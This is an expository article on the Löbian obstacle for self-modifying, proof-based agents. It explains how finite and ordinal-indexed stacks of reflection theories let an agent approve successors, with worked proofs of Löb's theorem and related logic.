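# Finite stacks of theories and the limit they put on self-modification

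## Why can an agent that acts on proofs not approve a successor with its own axioms?

A finite stack of theories lets a machine that acts only on formal proofs approve new versions of itself a limited number of times. A theory is a set of axioms together with the rules of logic, and its theorems are the sentences that follow from the axioms by proofs that a machine can check. Each theory in the stack proves that everything provable in the theory below it is true, so an agent that reasons in one theory can approve a successor that reasons in the next one down, until the stack ends. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) introduced the idea in a study of "tiling" agents, whose decision rules lead them to approve the building of agents much like themselves. The stack is needed because a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955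 prevents an agent from passing on its own axioms unchanged and proving the result safe.

### The agent and its rule

An agent that acts on proofs has a goal, a list of possible acts and a theory T. An act is safe if it either achieves the goal or leaves the world in some harmless default condition. Before performing an act b, the agent searches for a proof in T of the sentence Safe(b), which states that b is safe. It performs b only if it finds such a proof. Otherwise it does nothing, and the default condition follows.

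Fallenstein and Soares give a quantitative version in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*. Their agent has a clever but unreliable component, the suggester, which looks at the current observation and proposes an act together with a formal proof in T. The proof must show that the act's expected utility (the average score of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities) is at least that of a fixed fallback act, such as doing nothing. The agent checks the proof line by line, performs the act if the proof is valid, and otherwise falls back. The suggester therefore doesn't have to be trusted, but T does, because the agent is guaranteed to do at least as well as its fallback only if the theorems of T are true.

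Fallenstein and Soares, who work in the tradition of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), do not claim that real agents will work this way. According to the abstract in MIRI's *New report* (2015), real-world agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs, but the model was the best one then available for reasoning about a successor in general terms. The model also has a practical justification, because formal logic is poorly suited to reasoning about the physical world but well suited to reasoning about source code, and engineers already use it for software that must be very reliable, such as autopilots. Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, presents a small working system of this kind, an interpreter (a program that runs other programs) that accepts changes to its own rules only with a machine-checked proof, whether a person,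 a search procedure or a language model proposed them.

### Proofs that the parent has not seen

Now suppose one of the acts on the list is building a successor that follows the same rule with the same theory T. The rule also applies to this act, so the parent needs a proof that building the successor is safe.

A parent agent cannot check a successor worth building by working out what the successor will do in every situation and judging each act. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* argues that if a parent could compute all its successor's choices in advance, the successor would be no smarter than the parent. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this the Vingean principle, after Vernor Vinge, who had stressed how hard it is for people to predict machines more intelligent than they are. Even without great intelligence, a successor that runs for longer than its parent, or meets observations its parent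 never had, will find proofs that its parent did not foresee.

What the parent can do is read the successor's program. From the program it can prove a general statement:

for every act b, if the successor does b, then T proves Safe(b).

The statement it needs is slightly different:

for every act b, if the successor does b, then Safe(b).

A human reader who accepts the axioms of T also believes that whatever T proves is true, and so passes from "T proves it" to "it is so" without noticing. Fallenstein and Soares worked through the argument formally and found that this is the only troublesome step. The parent can establish from the source code that the successor either holds a valid proof for its act or takes its fallback. It can establish separately that the new fallback is as good as the old one. These facts yield the proof that the parent's rule demands only if the parent can also take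 the step from "T proves it" to "it is so".

### Writing provability, consistency and soundness as formulas

We can ask whether T can take this step only if the step can be expressed inside T. The usual example of a theory is Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed how to express statements about proofs in arithmetic by giving every formula and every proof a code number. Checking whether the number y codes a proof in T of the formula with code x is then a mechanical calculation on numbers, and PA can express any such calculation. The statement "there is a number y that codes a proof in T of the formula with code x" is therefore a formula of arithmetic, though a very long one. Logicians write □A for the arithmetical sentence that T proves A, and add a subscript, as in □_PA A, when they are discussing more than one theory. The notation T ⊢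 A is instead a statement about T, made from outside it, that T does prove A.

A theory is consistent if it proves no contradiction. A theory of arithmetic is consistent exactly when it does not prove 0 = 1, so the formula for the consistency of T is ¬□(0 = 1), or Con(T). A theory is sound if all its theorems are true. Soundness is stronger than consistency, since a theory can prove something false without contradicting itself.

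Soundness does not fit into one formula, because no formula of arithmetic picks out exactly the true sentences of arithmetic. It can only be spread over infinitely many axioms, one for each formula φ:

for every number n, □φ(n) → φ(n).

In words, if T proves that φ holds of n, then φ holds of n. These axioms form the soundness schema of T, also called uniform reflection. The agent's missing step is the instance in which φ is Safe and the numbers n code acts. Consistency is also a special case. If φ is the sentence 0 = 1, the axiom becomes □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, which is equivalent to ¬□(0 = 1) because 0 = 1 is false.

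### What Gödel and Löb proved

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem concerns that special case. If T is a consistent theory that includes PA and whose axioms a machine can recognise, then T does not prove Con(T).

A theory can be consistent without being sound. For example, adding the false axiom ¬Con(PA) to PA gives a theory that is consistent if PA is, because otherwise PA would prove Con(PA), which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. But the enlarged theory proves that some number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA, and no such number exists. An agent that reasoned in this theory would never derive a contradiction but would still act on falsehoods, so the parent has to establish that its successor's theory is sound, not just consistent.

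Löb's theorem covers every instance of the schema. It answered a question that Leon Henkin had raised in 1952, about a sentence that is equivalent to its own provability: does T prove it or not? Löb showed that T does, as a consequence of a general result:

if T ⊢ □A → A, then T ⊢ A.

By Löb's theorem, a theory proves "if A is provable, then A" only for sentences A that it already proves, and for those the implication is trivial. It therefore cannot prove the implication for any sentence it cannot decide.

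The textbook chapter *The Unprovability of Consistency* introduces Löb's proof through an old paradox with the same structure. Let S be the sentence "if S is true, then Santa Claus exists". Suppose S is true. Then its condition is met, so Santa Claus exists. We have shown that if S is true, then Santa Claus exists, which is exactly what S asserts. So S is true, and therefore Santa Claus exists. Löb's proof replaces "true" with "provable". Arithmetic can define provability, so S becomes a legitimate formula. But provability lacks half of truth's behaviour, □A → A, so the proof has to assume it.

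The argument needs three facts about the box, all of which hold when T includes PA.

- P1: if T proves A, then T proves □A. A proof is a finite object, and T can verify it by calculation.
- P2: T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B). Joining a proof of A → B to a proof of A gives a proof of B.
- P3: T proves □A → □□A. This is P1 again, with the reasoning carried out inside T.

It also needs the diagonal lemma, Gödel's method for building self-referring sentences, which gives a sentence S such that T proves S ↔ (□S → A). Suppose T proves □A → A. Then T proves each of the following lines.

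1. S → (□S → A), which is one half of the equivalence.
2. □(S → (□S → A)), from line 1 by P1.
3. □S → □(□S → A), from line 2 by P2.
4. □S → (□□S → □A), from line 3 by P2.
5. □S → □□S, by P3.
6. □S → □A, from lines 4 and 5.
7. □A → A, the assumption.
8. □S → A, from lines 6 and 7.
9. S, from line 8 and the other half of the equivalence.
10. □S, from line 9 by P1.
11. A, from lines 8 and 10.

The first six lines hold for any sentence A. Only line 7 uses the assumption, and T proves A in line 11.

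Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem. If T proves Con(T), it proves the equivalent sentence □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, so by Löb's theorem it proves 0 = 1. The diagonal lemma lets a list of axioms refer to the whole list, so a theory can include its own soundness schema among its axioms. But that schema contains the instance □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, so by the same reasoning the theory is inconsistent.

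### What this does to the agent

A theory that contained its own soundness schema would be inconsistent, so it would prove every sentence. An agent using it could prove any act safe, including disastrous ones, and its rule would no longer restrain it. An agent whose theory lacks the schema can be too restricted. Fallenstein and Soares consider a parent and successor that both reason in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which can formalise most of mathematics and are consistent as far as anyone knows. The general argument for approving the successor fails in this case, and the parent cannot justify even obviously harmless rewrites of itself. Following Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, they call this the Löbian obstacle. In their model, an agent that leaves its code alone counts as its own successor at the next step, so the obstacle also affects an agent that only wants to continue unchanged.

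Suppose T proved the instance the parent needs, that for every act b, if T proves Safe(b) then Safe(b). By the version of Löb's theorem for formulas with a variable, T would already prove that every act is safe. Fallenstein and Soares point out that in the setting with a fallback, T would prove that no possible act is worse than the new fallback, which would make the fallback the worst of all policies. So the parent could trust its successor's proofs in general only if T already proved every act safe, and then the proofs would be unnecessary. The parent can still approve a successor whose acts it can check one at a time, but the Vingean principle rules out such checking for the successors that matter.

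*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) considers a machine M that builds an assistant to search for proofs in M's own system. When the assistant reports that it has proved A, M can conclude □A but not A, so it must fetch the proof and check every line, even though the check is certain to succeed. Weaver's first remedy keeps M's theory and changes its rule of action, so that a proof of □A permits whatever a proof of A permits. This helps with the assistant, and also when M has a short proof that an astronomically long proof exists.

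This is not enough for a successor, because the parent then has a statement about all acts, "for every b that the successor does, □Safe(b)". Weaver proves that no consistent theory of this kind can always pass from "for every n, □A(n)" to "for every n, A(n)". Let A(n) be the formula "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in T". T proves "for every n, □A(n)" by considering two cases. If n does not code such a proof, a finite calculation establishes this, so A(n) is provable. If n does code one, T is inconsistent and proves everything, including A(n). If T could then pass to "for every n, A(n)", it would prove its own consistency.

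We could extend the rule again to accept statements of that form too. But sentences such as "A or □A" would still not permit the act, though they should, because M may be unable to prove either half. Having the agent delete every box before it reads a theorem doesn't work either. PA proves that if it proves its own consistency, then it is inconsistent, and deleting the boxes turns this theorem into the false statement "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1".

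How much of this is specific to arithmetic is debatable. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, shows that the most widely used formal logics of knowledge and belief satisfy P1, P2 and P3 when the box means "the agent knows" or "the agent believes". If sentences like S are added to a logic where knowledge implies truth, the agent knows every sentence, including false ones. These logics do not ordinarily contain such sentences, so his conclusion depends on adding them. He defends this by arguing that people can think about self-referring sentences, and that these logics often include common knowledge, which logicians define by a sentence that refers to itself. The second reason is weaker, because that definition never places the sentence in the condition of an "if", as S does, and logicians use it without contradiction. Still, the derivation above used only P1 to P3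 and the existence of S, so it applies to any formal reasoner with those features.

### A stronger theory can prove a weaker one sound

In Löb's proof, the box always means provability in T, the theory in which the reasoning takes place. The theorem therefore does not prevent a theory from proving that a weaker one is sound.

The set theory ZFC can prove that every theorem of Peano arithmetic (PA) is true. In ZFC the whole numbers form a set, and one can define which sentences of arithmetic are true of that set, starting with short sentences and building up to long ones. ZFC then proves that every axiom of PA is true in this sense and that the rules of logic lead only from true sentences to true ones. It therefore proves □_PA φ(n) → φ(n) for every formula φ of arithmetic. An agent that reasons in ZFC can read the program of a successor that acts only on proofs in PA and step from "PA proves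 that b is safe" to "b is safe", provided that arithmetic can express safety. ZFC cannot prove its own soundness this way because it cannot define truth for all its own sentences.

ZFC proves that PA is consistent, but PA cannot prove that ZFC is consistent. ZFC proves everything that PA proves about numbers, so if PA proved ZFC consistent, ZFC would prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent ZFC cannot do this.

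The stronger theory need not be as large as set theory. Adding the soundness schema of any sound theory T to its axioms gives a stronger theory that is also sound and proves T sound in one line. This theory does not prove its own soundness, because the new axioms are only about proofs from the old ones. Proving that would take a further schema, which gives a still stronger theory, and repeating this step produces the stack. Such a proof offers little comfort to someone who doubts T, since it assumes more than T does. But under the agent's rule, a proof in the stronger theory is already sufficient grounds for acting, and this includes building a successor.

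## How does a stack of theories let an agent approve its successors, and how many times?

A stack starts from a base theory, T_0, which must include Peano arithmetic (PA) so that it can express statements about proofs. Adding the soundness schema of T_0 gives a stronger theory, T_1, adding the soundness schema of T_1 gives T_2, and so on. In general, T_(n+1) consists of the axioms of T_n together with one new axiom for each formula φ:

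for every number k, □_n φ(k) → φ(k).

The arithmetical sentence □_n A expresses that T_n proves A, and n is the level of T_n. An agent that starts at level n can have n generations of approved successors, the last of which reasons in T_0.

Logicians studied such stacks long before anyone applied them to self-modifying agents. Solomon Feferman published a study of progressions of theories in 1962, and *Reducing $\omega$-model reflection to iterated syntactic reflection* (2021) still defines these progressions by repeating the soundness schema. According to *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (2025), each level adds infinitely many axioms because a single axiom saying that every theorem of T_n is true would need an extra symbol for "is true". A machine can still recognise these axioms by checking only a sentence's form.

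T_(n+1) contains everything in T_n and also proves that T_n is consistent, which T_n cannot prove if it is consistent. T_7 contains the soundness schemas of T_0 to T_6, so an agent in T_7 could build a successor in T_2, though this would leave only two further generations instead of six. No level contains its own soundness schema, so Löb's theorem does not make any level inconsistent.

### The parent's proof

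Let A_n be an agent that acts only on proofs in T_n. Its parent, A_(n+1), acts only on proofs in T_(n+1) and is considering building A_n. Call this act c. The parent needs a proof of Safe(c), which states that if the parent does c, then either the goal comes about or the world stays in the harmless default condition.

1. If the parent does c, then for every act b, if A_n does b, then □_n Safe(b).
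2. For every act b, □_n Safe(b) → Safe(b).
3. If the parent does c, then for every act b, if A_n does b, then Safe(b). This follows from lines 1 and 2.
4. If the parent does c and A_n then performs some act, the goal comes about or the default condition holds. This follows from line 3 and the meaning of Safe.
5. If the parent does c and A_n then performs no act, the default condition holds.
6. Safe(c). This follows from lines 4 and 5, because A_n either performs an act or does not.

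Line 1 follows from the successor's program. A_n sends a command to its motors only after its proof checker has accepted a proof in T_n that the act is safe, and T_(n+1) can prove this by analyzing the program. The proof also requires the assumption that the physical machine will run the program as written. Line 5 is another assumption about the world, that a successor that does nothing leaves it in the default condition. If building A_n used up something valuable, this would be false, and the parent would find no proof and build nothing.

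Line 2 is one of the new axioms of T_(n+1), with Safe in place of φ. An agent cannot take this step about its own theory. The rest of the proof would still work if parent and successor both reasoned in T_n.

The proof mentions the successor's acts only in the phrase "for every act b", so its length doesn't depend on how many acts A_n can choose from or how A_n searches for proofs. A_n may run on a faster computer, have more memory or use search methods that the parent could not have carried out itself, so the proof satisfies the Vingean principle.

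A_n can build A_(n−1), and lines 1 to 4 already cover that act. If A_n finds a proof in T_n that building A_(n−1) is safe, then by line 2 it is safe, and so is whatever A_(n−1) goes on to do. The first parent thus approves all its descendants with one proof, without knowing whether there will be any. Each descendant still has to find its own proof, one level lower, before it builds the next. A_0 cannot approve another agent in T_0 this way, because T_0 has no schema from which to derive line 2.

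### An untrusted suggester and seven rewrites

Fallenstein and Soares give the same proof for their agent with a suggester and a checker. The parent has made an observation and is considering an act that will leave the machine running a new program of the same kind, with its own suggester, theory and fallback. The parent's theory T must prove that this act has at least as much expected utility as the parent's own fallback act. The proof needs four facts.

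- The expected utility of the act is an average over what the successor may observe next. Each possible observation contributes the expected utility of the act that the successor will then take, weighted by the observation's probability. An extra term covers the case where the boundary between the agent and its environment breaks down, so that an observation followed by an act no longer describes what happens next.
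- If the successor always took its fallback act, this average would still be at least the expected utility of the parent's fallback act.
- For every observation, either the successor's theory T' proves that its act is at least as good as its fallback act, or the successor takes the fallback act. The parent learns this by reading the program.
- Whatever T' proves about such comparisons is so. This is the soundness schema for T'.

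From the last two facts, T proves that the successor does at least as well as its own fallback, whatever it observes. From this and the first two facts, T proves that building the successor is at least as good as the parent's fallback act.

Suppose the boundary breaks down with probability 0.1, an outcome worth 0.2. The successor makes one observation with probability 0.6, where its fallback act is worth 0.5, and another with probability 0.3, where its fallback act is worth 0.7. If it always fell back, the average would be 0.02 + 0.30 + 0.21 = 0.53. If the parent's fallback act is worth 0.5, the parent can approve the successor. The successor might find an act worth 0.9 after the first observation, which would raise the average to 0.77, but the parent doesn't need to know this.

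The proof assumes nothing about the new suggester. It may be much better than the old one at finding good acts, or it may be broken, in which case the successor falls back.

Engineers use the same division between an untrusted proposer and a small trusted checker. Amin traces it to LCF, a proof system that Robin Milner developed in the 1970s. In her own system, the checker accepted a change that lets a number be applied to other numbers to multiply them, so that (2 3 4) gives 24, because a proof showed that existing behaviour stayed the same. It rejected a change that would double every numerical result, for which no such proof exists. Her system does not move to a weaker theory with each change, because the program that checks the proofs is separate from the interpreter being changed. In Fallenstein and Soares's model, by contrast, the successor has its own checker, and the parent has to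 establish that the statements this checker accepts are true.

The fourth fact is unavailable if T and T' are the same theory, so Fallenstein and Soares take T_0 to be ZFC and suppose that the agent starts in T_7. It can approve a successor that reasons in T_6, which can approve one that reasons in T_5, and so on. After seven rewrites the agent reasons in ZFC and cannot justify an eighth by the same argument.

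Seven is only an example. The programmers could start the agent in T_1000, and a single checker could serve every level, with the level as a setting that each generation lowers by one. But the programmers have to choose some number before the agent starts. The agent uses up levels even when it has nothing to improve, because an unchanged agent counts as its own successor. To act again later, an agent in T_7 has to hand over to a copy of itself in T_6.

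The argument also depends on the choice of fallback. A Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design, rewrites itself only when it can prove that doing so is better than not doing so. Its fallback is in effect to carry on as the same machine. Fallenstein and Soares point out that such a machine cannot rule out that its own theory is inconsistent. If it were, the suggester might find a proof that exploits the inconsistency to support the best possible act, and the checker would accept it. The machine therefore cannot prove that any rewrite is strictly better than carrying on. Rewriting into a weaker theory does not help, because the doubt is about the theory the machine already uses.

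### Why trust every level?

If the axioms of T_0 are true of the whole numbers, then so are the axioms of every T_n. The proof is by induction. Suppose the axioms of T_n are true. Deduction from true sentences yields only true sentences, so all the theorems of T_n are true as well. Now take any new axiom of T_(n+1) and any number k. If T_n proves φ(k), then φ(k) is true, and so is □_n φ(k) → φ(k). If T_n does not prove φ(k), then □_n φ(k) is false, which makes the implication true. So the axioms of T_(n+1) are true too.

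Someone who accepts that the axioms of PA are true therefore has equally good reason to accept T_1 and T_1000. This argument has to be made outside the stack because it uses a notion of truth that no T_n can define for its own sentences. Designers can use it to justify starting an agent at level 7, but the agent cannot use it to justify T_7. The argument also requires every axiom of T_0 to be true, including any that describe the agent's surroundings. If T_0 contains a false assumption about the world, so does every level above it, and the assumption passes to every successor in the stack.

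T_1 can be inconsistent even if T_0 is consistent. Take T_0 to be PA together with the false axiom ¬Con(PA), our earlier example of a consistent but unsound theory. T_0 proves that PA proves 0 = 1. Every proof in PA is also a proof in T_0, so T_0 proves □_0(0 = 1). T_1 contains the axiom □_0(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, so T_1 proves 0 = 1 and is inconsistent.

When T_0 is ZFC, it is harder to say what makes its axioms true, since they concern all sets. Fallenstein and Soares show that every level is consistent by assuming that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists. Cardinals are the sizes of sets, and an inaccessible one is an infinite size too large to reach by taking all the subsets of a smaller set or by combining a smaller number of smaller sets. Set theorists arrange sets in stages, where each stage collects the sets whose members all appeared earlier. The stage that corresponds to an inaccessible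 cardinal is a model of ZFC, meaning that all the axioms hold if we consider only the sets in it. It also contains the ordinary whole numbers, so the argument above works with "true in this model" in place of "true". Fallenstein and Soares note that people usually make the same assumption to show that ZFC is consistent, although a much weaker one would do.

### What an agent at the lowest level can do

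An agent that reasons in T_0 can still perform any act it can prove safe, including building machines whose behaviour it can work out case by case. It can also build successors that reason in weaker theories, if T_0 proves those theories sound.

PA proves many weaker theories sound. Its strength comes largely from induction, the principle that if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. PA has an induction axiom for every property that a formula of arithmetic can express. The theory IΣ_m keeps only the induction axioms for formulas made of at most m alternating blocks of "there is" and "for every", starting with "there is", followed by a condition that a machine can check for any given numbers. In the early 1950s, Andrzej Mostowski proved that PA is reflexive, which means that it proves the consistency of every theory made from finitely many of its own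 axioms. When m is at least 1, IΣ_m is equivalent to such a theory, and PA proves its whole soundness schema as well as its consistency.

No formula of arithmetic defines truth for all sentences, but for any fixed limit on complexity, some formula defines truth for the sentences within it. Any finite set of PA's axioms falls within some limit, and PA proves each of those axioms true by the corresponding definition. Logicians can also rewrite any proof so that nothing in it is much more complex than its axioms and conclusion. PA then proves by induction on the length of a proof that every line is true, including the conclusion. *A note on fragments of uniform reflection in second order arithmetic* (2022) identifies the same two ingredients, partial definitions of truth and a finite list of axioms, in proofs of soundness for stronger theories. It adds that any sufficiently strong theory with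 finitely many axioms proves those axioms true. This does not contradict Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, because such a theory may lack the induction needed to pass from its axioms to all its theorems.

PA cannot prove its own soundness in this way, since there is no limit on the complexity of its axioms. For each particular m, PA proves that IΣ_m is consistent. It does not prove the general statement that IΣ_m is consistent for every m, because that statement implies that PA is consistent. Any contradiction in PA would use only finitely many axioms, so it would already be a contradiction in some IΣ_m.

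An agent in PA can therefore choose a number m and build a successor that reasons in IΣ_m, which can in turn build a successor in a weaker fragment. According to *Predicativity through transfinite reflection* (2014), logicians can restate well-known fragments of arithmetic as soundness principles added to a weaker theory, as Daniel Leivant and Lev Beklemishev did for the theories IΣ_m. These principles cover only formulas of limited complexity, but that is enough for each fragment to prove the next one down sound for simple statements. If Safe is a simple formula, an agent in IΣ_10 can approve nine more generations, the last of which reasons in IΣ_1.

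The parent may need to trust its successor on only one kind of statement. Primitive recursive arithmetic (PRA) is a weak theory that many logicians think captures the methods David Hilbert considered beyond doubt. *A Note on Iterated Consistency and Infinite Proofs* (2017) records that PA proves that PRA is right whenever PRA proves a statement of the form "there is a number with property P", where a machine can check P. "The goal comes about at some step" has this form if the surroundings are computable. PA even proves PRA's whole soundness schema, and Georg Kreisel and Azriel Lévy showed in the 1960s that adding this schema to PRA gives exactly PA. We could therefore have called PRA the base theory and PA level 1.

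ZFC can define truth for arithmetic and formalise the argument that all the levels built on PA are true. So an agent that has used its seven rewrites and reached ZFC can still build a successor at level 1000 of the stack over PA, provided that arithmetic can express safety. The limit of seven therefore applies only to rewrites that keep all of ZFC in the agent's theory. The total is still finite, because the agent must choose a definite level when it leaves ZFC, and each later successor must be at a lower level.

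### A stack of sets

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 draft also describes the descent in terms of sets, where each parent has an axiom that some set models its child's axioms. If U_0 is again ZFC, then U_1 is ZFC plus the axiom that some set is a model of ZFC, U_2 is ZFC plus the axiom that some set is a model of U_1, and so on.

The parent's proof uses the model in place of the schema. Suppose U_n proves Safe(b), and let M be the set that models U_n. Every theorem of U_n holds in M, so Safe(b) does too. The parent can prove this for all theorems at once because set theory can define truth inside a particular set, though not truth for all sets together. One new axiom at each level is therefore enough.

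The parent still has to get from "Safe(b) holds in M" to "Safe(b) is true", and this inference isn't valid for every model. Some models of ZFC contain extra elements that behave like whole numbers and come after all the ordinary ones. The statement "the goal is achieved at some step" could hold in such a model because of one of these extra numbers, even if the goal is never achieved in reality. The axiom must therefore require that M have no whole numbers besides the ordinary ones. M then agrees with the real world on every statement of arithmetic, so the parent can approve its successor if Safe(b) is a statement of arithmetic.

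The draft is wrong to equate the existence of a set that models ZFC with the existence of an inaccessible cardinal. An inaccessible cardinal supplies such a set, but the converse fails, even if we require the model to have the ordinary whole numbers. Suppose that U_1, with this requirement, proved that an inaccessible cardinal exists. By a standard argument, some stage below an inaccessible cardinal is already a model of ZFC. The stage at the inaccessible cardinal contains this smaller model, so it satisfies U_1. U_1 would then prove that it has a model and is therefore consistent, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out unless U_1 is inconsistent.

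The assumption behind U_1 is far weaker than the existence of an inaccessible cardinal. Below an inaccessible cardinal there is an infinite increasing sequence of stages that model ZFC. The first satisfies U_0, the second contains the first and so satisfies U_1, the third satisfies U_2, and so on. One inaccessible cardinal is therefore enough to justify every finite level of the stack of sets.

U_1 is stronger than every finite level of the stack that Fallenstein and Soares build on ZFC with soundness schemas. Given one model M of ZFC with the ordinary whole numbers, U_1 can prove, by the level-by-level argument for trusting the stack, that every T_n holds in M. The existence of one such model is therefore enough to show that all these theories are consistent and that the arithmetic statements they prove are true.

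## Can the stack be made higher than every finite number?

With a finite stack, programmers have to decide before the agent starts how many generations it can have. They can leave the number open by starting the agent at a level above all the finite ones. Such levels are numbered with ordinals, which continue counting past all the whole numbers.

### Counting past the whole numbers

The first ordinal after all the whole numbers is ω. Then ω+1, ω+2 and so on follow, and the first ordinal after all of those is ω·2. The first ordinal after all the multiples ω·2, ω·3, ω·4, ... is ω², and the first after all the powers ω², ω³, ω⁴, ... is ω^ω. The first after all the towers ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω), ... is ε_0, which is also the first ordinal α for which ω^α = α. Some ordinals come immediately after another, as 5 comes after 4 and ω+1 comes after ω. Others, such as ω, ω·2 and ω², have no ordinal immediately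 before them, and logicians call these limit ordinals.

An ordinal describes a way of arranging things in order. The whole numbers in their usual order have the pattern ω. If we move 0 to the end, giving 1, 2, 3, ..., 0, the pattern is ω+1. All the even numbers followed by all the odd ones have the pattern ω·2. Software version numbers such as 3.14, with no limit on either part, have the pattern ω².

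Every ordinal below ε_0 can be written as a finite sum of powers of ω in decreasing order, with the exponents written in the same way, as in ω^(ω+1)·2 + ω³·5 + 7. To compare two ordinals, we start with their first terms. The ordinal whose first term has the larger exponent is larger or, if the exponents are equal, the one with the larger multiplier. If the first terms are the same, we compare the next ones. So ω²·4 is larger than ω²·3 + ω·1000 + 9. A short program can make these comparisons, so a machine can use these ordinals as levels.

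Every descending sequence of ordinals is finite. Below ω², every ordinal has the form ω·a + b, where a and b are whole numbers. In a descending sequence a never rises. While a stays the same, b must fall at every step, so a can stay the same for only finitely many steps. When a falls, b can jump to any whole number, but a can fall only finitely many times, so the sequence must end. The same reasoning, applied repeatedly, covers ω³, the higher powers of ω and finally every ordinal below ε_0.

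### Levels at and beyond ω

For any ordinal α, let T_α consist of the axioms of T_0 together with the soundness schema of T_β for every β smaller than α. For finite α these are the same theories as before. T_ω contains the soundness schemas of all the finite levels, and T_(ω+1) also contains the soundness schema of T_ω. A program that recognises the axioms of every level has to refer to its own code, because the schema for T_β mentions the axioms of T_β, which the same program recognises. Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger use the diagonal lemma to construct a formula that refers to itself in this way in *Feferman's completeness theorem* (2024).

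Suppose an agent at level α considers building a successor at level β. If β is smaller than α, the soundness schema of T_β is among the axioms of T_α, and the agent's proof works as it did for finite levels. If β is at least α, T_β contains all the axioms of T_α, and T_α can prove this. If T_α also proved that T_β is sound, it would prove its own soundness, and by Löb's theorem it would be inconsistent. So the general argument lets the agent approve a successor exactly when the successor's level is lower. Since each generation lowers the level and no sequence of ordinals can decrease forever, every line of descent is finite.

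But a line of successors that starts at ω can be arbitrarily long. An agent in T_ω can approve a successor in T_5 or in T_1000000, and the programmers don't have to choose the level.

The agent must name a definite number when it builds the successor. T_ω proves each T_n sound separately, but it doesn't prove that all of them are sound, just as PA proves each IΣ_m consistent without proving that all of them are. Every proof in T_ω uses only finitely many axioms, so it is already a proof in some T_n. If T_ω could prove all the T_n sound, it would prove itself sound. An agent in T_ω therefore can't approve a successor that will pick its own finite level later, unless the parent sets a maximum level. An agent at level ω+1 can approve such a successor, because it can build one in T_ω.

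Higher levels allow more such choices. From ω·2 an agent can drop to ω+n for any number n. After n more generations its descendant is at level ω and can choose a number again, and by then it may know much more about how many generations it needs. An agent at ω·5 has five such choices ahead of it, and an agent at ω² first chooses how many there will be.

The argument for trusting the finite levels also works for the levels above them. If every level below T_α has only true axioms, then so does T_α, which means no level can be the lowest one with a false axiom. Therefore no level has a false axiom, provided that the axioms of T_0 are true and the order of the levels really has no endless descent.

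### A clock that counts generations

The length of a line depends on what the agents choose at the limit levels, so we can fix a rule to get definite numbers. *Slow Consistency* (Friedman, Rathjen and Weiermann, 2012) gives each limit ordinal up to ε_0 a sequence of smaller ordinals that approach it. The n-th approximation to ω is n, to ω² is ω·n, to ω³ is ω²·n, and to ω^ω is ω^n. In a longer sum only the last term changes, so the n-th approximation to ω² + ω·3 is ω² + ω·2 + n.

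Suppose a clock starts at the number n. When the clock reads k, an agent at a limit level builds its successor at the k-th approximation to that level, and the clock does not change. An agent at any other level above 0 builds its successor one level lower, and the clock advances by one. At level 0 the line ends and the clock stops. Its final reading is H_α(n), where α is the starting level. The function H_α is called a Hardy function, after the mathematician G. H. Hardy.

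| Starting level | Clock at the start | Level of the first successor | Clock at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| ω | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| ω·2 | 10 | ω+10 | 40 |
| ω² | 10 | ω·10 | 10,240 |
| ω³ | 3 | ω²·3 | 2^402,653,184 × 402,653,184 |

From level ω at time 10, the agent drops to level 10, and ten more generations bring the clock to 20. A descent through ω therefore doubles the clock. From ω² at time 10, the agent drops to ω·10, and ten doublings take the clock from 10 to 10,240. The clock advances in 10,230 of these generations and stays the same in the other 11, so the line has 10,241 generations.

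A descent through ω² that starts at time n doubles the clock n times, which multiplies it by 2^n. From ω³ at time 3, the agent drops to ω²·3 and then makes three of these descents. The first takes the clock from 3 to 24, and the second takes it from 24 to 24 × 2^24, or 402,653,184. The third takes it to a number with more than 121 million digits.

The programmers could have matched either line with a finite stack, but they would have had to choose the starting level in advance. A start at level 10,241 allows as many generations as the line from ω², and even the last number in the table is easy to write down and use as a level. If the clock measures how long a machine has been running, the number of generations allowed to an agent at level ω² depends on when it first needs a successor, which the programmers may be unable to predict. PA proves that the clock stops from any particular level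 below ε_0, but it does not prove the general statement for all such levels, which is closely related to Goodstein's theorem about sequences of whole numbers.

### Which levels have usable names?

To check a proof in T_α, a machine must recognise the axioms of T_α, so it needs a name for α and a program that puts the smaller levels in order. An ordinal is computable if some program can order whole numbers in the same pattern as the ordinals below it. There are more ordinals than programs, so some ordinals are not computable. The smallest of these is the Church–Kleene ordinal, which is far above ε_0, and every level of the stack is below it.

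Kleene devised a system, O, that names all the computable ordinals. As *Truth and Turing* defines it, 0 names the ordinal 0. If a names α, then suc(a) names α+1. If a program e produces an endless list of names, each below the next, then lim(e) names the first ordinal above all those named on the list. The expression lim(e) is short, but whether it is a correct name depends on everything e will ever produce.

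No algorithm can tell the correct names from the incorrect ones. Alan Turing proved this for a similar system in *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939). If there were such an algorithm, a machine could use it to list the correct names and join the orderings they describe end to end into one long ordering. This ordering would be computable, so it would have a correct name on the list. But it would also be longer than every ordering on the list, including itself, which is impossible. Turing added that the result still holds if we keep only some of the correct names, as long as every computable ordinal has at least one.

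An incorrect name for a level can make an agent's theory inconsistent. *Turing's and Feferman's Results on Recursive Progressions*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a program e whose first output is suc(lim(e)). The theory at lim(e) contains the theories of all the levels that e lists, so it contains the theory at suc(lim(e)), which includes the soundness schema for the theory at lim(e). The theory at lim(e) therefore proves its own soundness and is inconsistent, so an agent that reasoned in it could prove any act safe.

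Programmers therefore can't make a machine accept every correct name and no others. They have to restrict it to a family of names they have checked themselves, such as the sums of powers of ω below ε_0.

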